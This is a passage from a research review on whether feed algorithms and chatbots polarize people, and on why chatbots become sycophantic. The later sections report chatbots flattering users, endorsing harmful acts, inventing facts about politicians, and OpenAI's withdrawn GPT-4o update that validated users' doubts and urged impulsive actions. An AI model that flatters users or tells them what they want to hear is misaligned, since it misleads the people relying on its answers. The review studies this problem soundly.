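Nyhan and colleagues changed the political mix of the feed more directly. From late September to late December 2020, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower for about half of 23,377 users. The share of such posts in those users' feeds fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources near the middle filled much of the gap.

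The researchers found no measurable effect on any of their eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, extreme views and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People also partly compensated for the change. They were more likely to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts they saw, and less likely to engage with posts from the other side.

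In a related experiment, Guess and his coauthors removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization did not change, but they knew less about current news, because reshared posts came more often from trustworthy than untrustworthy sources.

Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run these experiments but could not block the results. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the outside academic who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda". Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so people with the ordinary feed saw less misinformation than usual.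 The comparison may therefore make Facebook's normal algorithm look better at filtering out misinformation than it is. It is less clear that this affects the findings on polarization.

### Recommended videos on YouTube

YouTube has faced a stronger accusation than Facebook. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century" because its recommendations seemed to become ever more extreme. This idea, known as the rabbit hole theory, goes further than the filter bubble, in which a platform only shows people more of what they already agree with.

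Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just seen, and others got three. Each person watched up to five videos, which took an average of 23 minutes.

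The recommendations affected what people watched. With the slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions hardly changed. The largest statistically significant effect on policy attitudes was a shift of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

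The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole theory with 1,032 people. Some watched a series of minimum wage videos that became more extreme, and others watched a series that stayed at the same level. The increase made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not become progressively more extreme, and were slightly more moderate after an extreme video. But these recommendations did not take people's viewing history into account, so they could not show what YouTube would recommend to a long-time fan of extreme videos.

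Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did consider viewing history. They had automated accounts copy real users' viewing, then compared those that kept copying with those that switched to following recommendations by fixed rules. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, when accounts with a history of extreme videos switched to moderate ones, YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too, so a viewer who wants to get out of a YouTube filter bubble can apparently do so quite easily.

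The experiments by Liu and colleagues are strong evidence against sudden radicalization, but the two sets of recommendations differed by only one video in four. A larger difference might have had a larger effect.

### Political effects on X

The latest experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find that a feed can change opinions. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Unlike the researchers on the Meta project, they could measure the effect of switching a feed algorithm on as well as off.

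Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Across all questions on policy and current events, opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

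Among the people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3% more likely. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often. People new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who switches to the chronological feed after years of using the algorithm would still follow such accounts and see their posts there. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram.

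Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed want more control over what they see, and may also react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out differences in personality.

In this experiment, X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, so its influence was closer to what this reference calls slant than to a filter bubble. The algorithm also personalized feeds by promoting activists from the user's own side more strongly. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and barely among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure.

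Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) studied hostile political posts in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 X users, and moved those posts up or down. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points cooler toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

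The effect is small, but it appeared within ten days. Showing people fewer like-minded posts on Facebook for three months had no measurable effect on the same kind of feeling. One reason may be that Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, while Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including non-political ones such as wedding photos.

### Why exposure can change while attitudes do not

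In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, the average user's feed contained 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. If the same was true of the missing posts, people lost three or four like-minded political posts a day, and they still had television, friends and the rest of the internet.

People also don't give every post the same weight. Someone may scroll past ten posts from the other party and remember one from a friend. By the fall of 2020, most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Biden, so a few more posts gave them little reason to change their minds. The effects on X appeared on newer questions, such as the Trump investigations, not on party loyalty, which people tend to keep for years.

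The Leung and Urminsky experiments fit this pattern. Few people have a firm opinion about caffeine, and the participants were reading about it to form one, so a page of one-sided search results can account for much of what they know. By contrast, someone scrolling through a feed has usually not asked a question.

Social media may still affect people's politics. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, experiments that had people leave a platform entirely have sometimes found political changes. For example, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization. But quitting removes the posts, the people and the time spent there all at once, so these experiments cannot show that the algorithm caused the changes.

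### What short experiments miss about years of use

By 2020, many Facebook users had been on the platform for a decade. If its algorithm had shaped their views, three months with a different feed might not undo that, just as switching off X's algorithm did not undo its effects. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their experiment's effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of earlier use. An experiment with people new to a platform would be more informative.

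Feeds can also change what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians and publishers have a reason to write more of them, and everyone then sees angrier posts, including people with a chronological feed. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users cannot detect this, because both groups read posts from the same writers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the experiment by Guess and colleagues. In the paper's own Twitter experiment, people felt worse about the other side after reading tweets chosen by the algorithm than after reading those from a chronological feed. The experiment measured these feelings right after each tweet, so it is unclear whether they last.

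Averages can also hide effects on small groups. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and the fifth who got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources would number nearly 48 million. If a feed radicalized one in a thousand of them, none of these experiments could have detected this serious problem. Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough people willing to watch 23 minutes of video, and they doubt that a controlled experiment could reliably find effects much smaller than those they were looking for.

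## What changes when people search by conversation

People often word a search to suit what they already believe, and Leung and Urminsky found that one-sided queries can shift people's beliefs whether they use Google or ChatGPT. Chatbots could make this worse if people ask them more one-sided questions than they ask a search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* with two experiments using a 2023 version of GPT-4. The experiments are small and the model is old, but no later study seems to have repeated their main measurement.

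### The same documents through a search page and a chatbot

The researchers chose three disputed topics: universal health care, student debt relief, and federal money for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. For each topic they collected 47 documents, with 18 in favor, 20 against and 9 neutral.

In the first experiment, 115 Americans stated their position on one topic and then researched it in these documents with a randomly assigned tool. Some used a web search page that listed titles with short previews. Others used a chatbot that wrote neutral answers from the documents, with or without links to its sources. Everyone had to enter at least three queries. Afterward they wrote a short essay and rated two new articles, one that agreed with their position and one that opposed it.

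Researchers measured one-sided questioning by sorting each person's queries into those that fit the person's position, those that went against it, and neutral ones. They did this without knowing which tool the person had used. The score is the number of queries that fit minus the number that went against, divided by the person's total number of queries. For example, someone who supports funding sanctuary cities and asks three questions about the benefits and two about the drawbacks scores (3 − 2) / 5, or 20%. Someone who asks only neutral questions scores 0%.

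| Average result | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided questioning | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Change of attitude toward own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Lean of the essay toward own side | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chatbot users asked about 3.5 questions each, so a score of 15% means roughly one extra question in favor of their own side for every two people. References made no difference, and people clicked on fewer than one per session on average.

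Chatbot users preferred the article that agreed with them about twice as strongly as web searchers did. Sharma and colleagues call this opinion polarization, but that term seems too strong, because the chatbot users' stated opinions hadn't moved, and their opinions and essays were no more one-sided than the web searchers'.

The comparison may also make web search look less biased than it is. Someone who types "sanctuary cities funding" reveals no opinion but still has to choose among the results. The web searchers opened an average of 4.48 articles on their own side and 3.28 on the other, a split of 58% to 42%. That gap is about as large as the chatbot users' score for one-sided questions, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. Chatbot users may have shown in the wording of their questions some of the same bias that web searchers showed in their choice of links. The study's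 search engine was also cruder than Google. It looked for words that sounded like those in the query, which may have discouraged people from typing whole sentences.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 148 more people a chatbot biased either toward their position or against it. To create the bias, they removed documents supporting the other side and instructed the model to favor the side that remained. In early trials, very strong instructions had made the chatbot state opinions instead of answering, and users quickly lost interest, so the researchers toned the instructions down.

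People scored 42.9% for one-sided questioning with the agreeing chatbot, 15.6% with a neutral one and 12.3% with the opposing one. The neutral group was the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment, so the second experiment doesn't independently confirm the first. The comparison between the agreeing and opposing chatbots is sounder, because the researchers recruited both groups for the same experiment.

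Users did not rate the chatbot that agreed with them as significantly more biased than the neutral one, but they did notice bias in the one that opposed them. CNTI's interviews suggest that people mostly check answers that contradict what they think, so a chatbot biased toward its user's views may go unchecked for a long time.

The agreeing chatbot moved people 0.27 points further toward their own side on the six-point scale, compared with 0.00 points for the neutral one. This difference falls just short of statistical significance. The opposing chatbot did little to broaden people's questions, but the essays its users wrote leaned toward their own side by only 15.6%, compared with 34.8% in the neutral group. That difference is also borderline. People seem to use opposing arguments if a chatbot supplies them, but not necessarily to ask for more.

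### Why conversation might invite one-sided questions

Sharma and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither directly. One is that full sentences leave more room for opinions than keywords do. A participant researching student debt began a question with "College here in the USA is disgusting overpriced and greedy". *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) describes a small study in which two participants said they used keywords for web search and full questions for a chatbot, and seven others followed the same pattern.

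The other is that conversation encourages people to agree. People tend to adapt to the way their partner speaks, and it is natural to stay on a subject the partner has just raised. One participant, apparently accepting an offer from the chatbot, wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities. Training that rewards agreement could make such offers more common. But if people were only following the chatbot's lead, the opposing chatbot should have led them to ask opposing questions, and it didn't.

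A third possible cause is that a chat window doesn't show people what is available. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, had people in New York and New Jersey choose a live event from several thousand listings, with a chance to win tickets to it. Some used menus and a search box, some used a chatbot, and others used menus and an AI-powered search box. Chatbot users often searched too narrowly or asked for kinds of events that weren't in the catalog, and they tended to pick from the top of the list. People who had menus and AI valued their chosen event about 22% more than those who had only the chatbot. People looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with the chatbot.

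These were choices about concerts and games, so the study isn't direct evidence about political opinions. But it helps answer the objection to Sharma and colleagues' work that a newer model might behave differently. Allu and Kagan got similar results with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which suggests that a better model doesn't help much if people don't know what to ask for.

*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the diaries of people learning in their free time. People started with a narrow query in 32 of 98 entries about ChatGPT and 5 of 140 about Google. ChatGPT users often asked for something that fit their own situation or continued an old conversation. The researchers warn against treating these counts as measurements. A narrow question also isn't necessarily one-sided, since "Does Oregon's rent cap apply to my building?" doesn't favor anyone.

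### The case for a summary of both sides

When a chatbot summarizes both sides of an issue, its users don't choose which links to open, so they can't skip the articles they disagree with. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and it may explain why their chatbot users asked more one-sided questions but wrote equally balanced essays. The argument depends on the summary being fair, and even then people may not give both sides the same attention.

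In a California experiment described in *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures, and others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This is encouraging for chatbots with vetted sources, but the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot compares with an open web search, because the other voters also had an official guide.

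Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, did make that comparison, with a more recent model. They had 194 people research one of four familiar questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Before and after their research, people listed the arguments they knew on both sides. Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average and search engine users with 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also reasoned about equally well when they explained their positions.

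Attitudes changed in much the same way in both groups too. About two thirds of people in each group kept the same attitude, while 16.3% of the chatbot users and 17.7% of the search engine users came to hold a stronger one. With either tool, people who already had strong opinions tended to find fewer new arguments and reason less critically. The study is too small to detect modest differences, and most participants were highly educated people in South Africa. The researchers recorded the queries but did not report how one-sided they were, so the study can't confirm or refute the finding that people ask a chatbot more one-sided questions.

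Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* used two nationally representative US samples to compare ChatGPT with Google Search for learning about crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with either tool than with no help, and the differences between them were mostly small.

According to Yu and colleagues, however, a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, found that people gained shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries than from web searches. The advice they then gave was also shallower, and other people were less likely to follow it. These findings may be compatible with the other studies, because someone who has read a summary may be able to list as many arguments as someone who has read five articles and still understand them less well.

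### The British trials

The largest direct test of political beliefs comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in Britain researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. They rated true and false statements before and after.

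Whether people used a chatbot or a search engine, they came to believe true statements more and false ones less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". Looking things up also made people's political views slightly more progressive, by about the same amount with either tool. A shift to the left after using a chatbot therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot was more slanted than a web search would have been.

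The claim that the two tools are equally effective is less certain. On the researchers' statistical scale, the effect of research on telling true from false was 0.26, and the estimated difference between the tools was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. To show equivalence, that whole range would have to lie within the effects the researchers had defined as negligible, from −0.05 to 0.05. Luettgau and colleagues instead treat the result as support for equivalence because the range covers all of those negligible effects. The trial makes a large difference unlikely, but one tool's effect could still be up to 50% larger than the other's.

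The trial also found no difference in "extremism", but it measured extremism by how often people crossed from one side of an issue to the other. It would not have counted a person who went from mildly to strongly opposing immigration, which is the kind of change people worry about when they call chatbots echo chambers.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs measurably more than the ordinary chatbot did. This seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, in which the agreeing chatbot had clear effects, possibly because Sharma and colleagues also removed the opposing documents, while the British researchers changed only the instructions. The instructions may also have been weak, since a single openly persuasive conversation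 moved opinion considerably in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) fits the first explanation. It separately tested the effects of content and tone in AI search answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Biased information strongly affected people's attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. When people know little about a subject, the choice of facts seems to matter more than flattery.

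Most of these experiments assign people a controversy to research. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations and found that people mostly use chatbots for practical political tasks, with looking for information, writing and working with documents making up 89.5% of users' political messages. Someone who wants help with a housing benefit form has less reason to ask a slanted question than someone writing an essay on whether rents should be capped.

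### Answers that people don't check

Even a neutral question can get a false answer that suits the user. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) call it a "Chat-Chamber" when a chatbot gives people false information that fits their views and they accept it without checking. They asked 114 people in India and Ireland to use either Google or ChatGPT 3.5, a long-outdated model without web search, to find out which openly LGBTQ politicians had won office.

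ChatGPT users got far fewer correct answers about politicians than Google users did. On a question about members of India's state legislatures, 3 of the 25 ChatGPT users got a correct answer, compared with 24 of the 25 Google users. In Ireland, 1 of 34 ChatGPT users correctly identified members of the lower house of parliament, compared with 18 of 30 Google users. ChatGPT invented some politicians and described others as gay although they had never said they were.

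Interviews with 23 participants showed how such errors could seem plausible. One man accepted that a politician was gay because the politician had long hair, no beard and problems with his wife. A participant who read that India's parliament had four LGBTQ members found this normal, given growing acceptance of LGBTQ people in the area. Only 2 of the 11 ChatGPT users had checked their answers, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users. Several ChatGPT users said its answers were clear and detailed, and that checking them was too much work.

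The evidence that people accepted the answers because they were agreeable is weaker. Jacob and colleagues did not measure participants' views beforehand, and most of their interviewees were students or recent graduates in their twenties. Of the 22 wrong answers about India's state legislatures, 16 denied that any openly LGBTQ person had ever won a seat, which would have pleased few people who wanted more representation. The tools themselves also partly explain the difference in checking. Google users had to compare several websites to find an answer, and some counted this as checking.

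Not checking a chatbot's answers may do little harm when they are accurate. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people picked the best of several options using Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users visited fewer other websites, but their choices were no worse. Current chatbots with web search would probably avoid many of the errors in the Chat-Chamber study, though people who have learned to trust them may be even less inclined to check for the rest.

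*The News with ChatGPT* found signs of this problem with a newer model than ChatGPT 3.5. In an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, those who got their news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at telling false information from true. Across more than 80,000 political queries in 11 countries, GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News did, which may partly explain the result. But people did worst when they used GPT-4o as a chatbot, so the conversation itself probably contributed too.

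## Why chatbots tell users what they want to hear

People get answers that suit them partly because they ask one-sided questions and partly because chatbots learn to agree with users, largely in post-training. If the people who rate answers slightly prefer agreement, the chatbot can develop a strong tendency to agree.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Suppose a user writes that rent caps always shrink the supply of homes. The chatbot could agree (answer a) or reply that the effect differs between cities (answer b). Raters see many pairs like this one and choose the answer they prefer. The reward model learns a score for each answer, r(a) and r(b), and a standard formula turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a rater prefers a:

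> P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, r(a) has to be 0.20 higher than r(b) to match their choices, because the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45 is 0.20.

The company then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it can drift from its earlier behavior. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under ideal conditions, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes for high scores. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

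With a β of 20, a score advantage of 0.20 for agreeing multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(20 × 0.20), or about 55. A chatbot that used to agree half the time, at odds of 1 to 1, now agrees at odds of 55 to 1, or about 98% of the time.

The value of 20 is only an example, since companies disclose little about how they train commercial models. With a β of 5, the same preference would lead to agreement 73% of the time. The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training. A chatbot that agreed once in a thousand times would still agree only about 5% of the time after training with a β of 20. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little effect on questions where the model is already confident of the right answer.

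The same calculation can produce a chatbot that usually corrects the user. Suppose raters also care about accuracy, enough to choose the correction 60% of the time if they had no preference for agreement. That adds 0.41 to the correction's score, more than the 0.20 for agreement, so the chatbot agrees only about 2% of the time.

Raters' dislike of blatant flattery makes a chatbot less likely to agree with users only if training is gentle. Suppose the chatbot has ten equally likely ways to agree. Raters prefer nine of them to a correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is so gushing that they prefer the correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answers score lower than the correction on average, so very gentle training, with a very small β, would make agreement slightly rarer. With a β of 20, the gushing answer almost disappears, the nine tactful ones become much more common, and the chatbot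 agrees about 98% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief about the answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

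The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and more truthful on the rest. The reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, but scoring agreement higher on a third of the questions that contain a misconception is still a serious fault.

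### What raters reward

Early evidence that raters prefer agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues. They analyzed human ratings that the AI company Anthropic had published, described each pair of answers by 23 features, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favored truthful answers, and the team wrote only that the data "somewhat" encouraged agreement.

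*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so citing this work as proof that raters like flattery, as people often do, is too simple. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI model to grade the answers in three collections of human ratings on how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

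In Anthropic's collection, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining cases, and splitting those evenly gives about 55%, the figure in the example above. The same calculation gives 54% for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 51% for Community Alignment, which gathered ratings in five countries to study differences in values.

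Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. The collections differed most on mistaken claims about morality and relationships. In response to such claims, voters in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in Anthropic's collection, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer was preferred by 2 points.

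One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters write their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that someone who writes a question with a mistaken premise will probably believe the premise when rating the answers, and so prefer the answer that accepts it. A separate rater might not share the mistake. But the three collections differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this idea directly.

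Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a good case that raters don't simply want flattery. But their results don't rule out human ratings as a cause, because a 55% preference for agreement is enough to produce a strong habit if training optimizes for it strongly. A reward model trained mostly on conversations in which the user is right could also learn to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong.

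Using an AI model instead of people to score the answers does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request had not mentioned sycophancy.

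The researchers trained a small Meta model with 20 such sets of instructions, and with 20 sets that rewarded the opposite qualities. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers after training with the original sets, and in 36.9% after training with the opposite ones. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked the qualities because they were likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects.

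### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it was too agreeable. The company had finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt in response on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

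OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the rent example, the update gave more weight to the 0.20 for agreement and less to the 0.41 for accuracy.

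The tests before the release did not catch this. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers.

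OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

This evidence comes from OpenAI's account of its own mistake, which the company calls an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Still, the account is unusually direct evidence that users' approval can make a commercial chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days because the change was sudden and blatant, but people might not notice a chatbot that became slightly more agreeable with each update.

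### Advice about personal conflicts

Other chatbots are also more agreeable than people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

That figure covers three kinds of text. The first was 3,027 requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's action 48 percentage points more often than the human answers did, which endorsed it 39% of the time. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to a 2025 preprint of the study. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers other users had judged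 to be at fault, and the models sided with the writers in 51% of cases. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these.

The 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a difference in percentage points. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, they counted 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice. The models may often have answered without taking a side.

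To find out how such answers affect people, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticized them. The table shows how the ratings of people who were supported differed from the ratings of people who were criticized, on a seven-point scale.

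| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person, 75% of people who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. This may be because the supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

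People also rated the supportive replies as 9% to 15% better, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. In one of the experiments, people who believed that a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI. The supportive replies affected both groups' judgments equally, so people can evidently be skeptical of a chatbot and still let it convince them that they were right.

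Participants often described the supportive chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the chatbots had merely taken their side. The more objective participants considered the adviser, the more its supportive reply strengthened their belief that they were right and reduced their willingness to make amends. This fits the idea that agreement is more convincing when it appears neutral. But the researchers did not control how objective participants thought the adviser was, so participants could instead have called it objective because it had convinced them.

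The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared support with criticism and had no neutral chatbot, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested an agreeable chatbot against a neutral one on 1,099 people, using conflict scenarios. After one conversation, users of the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. In a three-week study of personal advice, the agreeable chatbot made people surer of their views than a challenging one did, but not significantly surer than a neutral one.

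These findings suggest that an agreeable chatbot may do less harm than the table implies to someone who would otherwise have gotten a neutral reply. The potential harm is greater for someone who would otherwise have asked a candid friend. The findings don't contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, since the questions differed.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues found similar effects of agreement in political conversations in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). According to Batista and Griffiths's summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic than average afterward. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people's self-image became similarly inflated over three weeks and found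 that it did not, so this effect may be short-lived or limited to certain conversations.

Batista and Griffiths also report that people rated agreeable chatbots as less biased. Nikhil Sharma and his coauthors found much the same with their biased chatbots. A chatbot that agrees with everyone may therefore get fewer complaints about bias than one that treats everyone fairly, which makes users' complaints a poor way to find sycophancy.

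### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

Agreement can mislead even people who reason well and have no wish to be flattered. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that rent caps usually shrink the supply of homes. She tells a chatbot she suspects that they do, and it describes a city where many landlords sold their buildings after a cap. She thinks such an example is twice as likely to come up if caps usually shrink supply, so her odds rise from even to 2 to 1. Four more examples of the same kind each double the odds, bringing them to 32 to 1, so she is now about 97% sure.

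At each step she applied Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. It multiplies the old odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Her only mistake was to use two as the multiplier. The chatbot chose the examples because they matched her suspicion, and with hundreds of cities to choose from, it could have found five whether or not caps usually shrink supply. The correct multiplier is therefore one, and she should still be at 50%, even though all five examples may be true.

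Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. In their model, each user states a belief with a probability equal to their confidence in it, and the chatbot then gives examples as if that belief were true. Across many users, the average confidence in each belief stays the same, so the group learns nothing, but individual users become more and more certain. In the rent example, after a long enough conversation, about half the users would be nearly sure that caps usually shrink supply, and the other half would be nearly sure that they don't.

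They then tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. People often guess a narrower rule, that the numbers rise by two. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed another sequence that fit the true rule. If someone had guessed "rises by two", 8-10-12 would seem to confirm the guess, while 2-8-14 would show that it was wrong. In each of three rounds, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

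| Sequences from the chatbot | People who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Users of the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as people whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses, and they also became slightly more confident.

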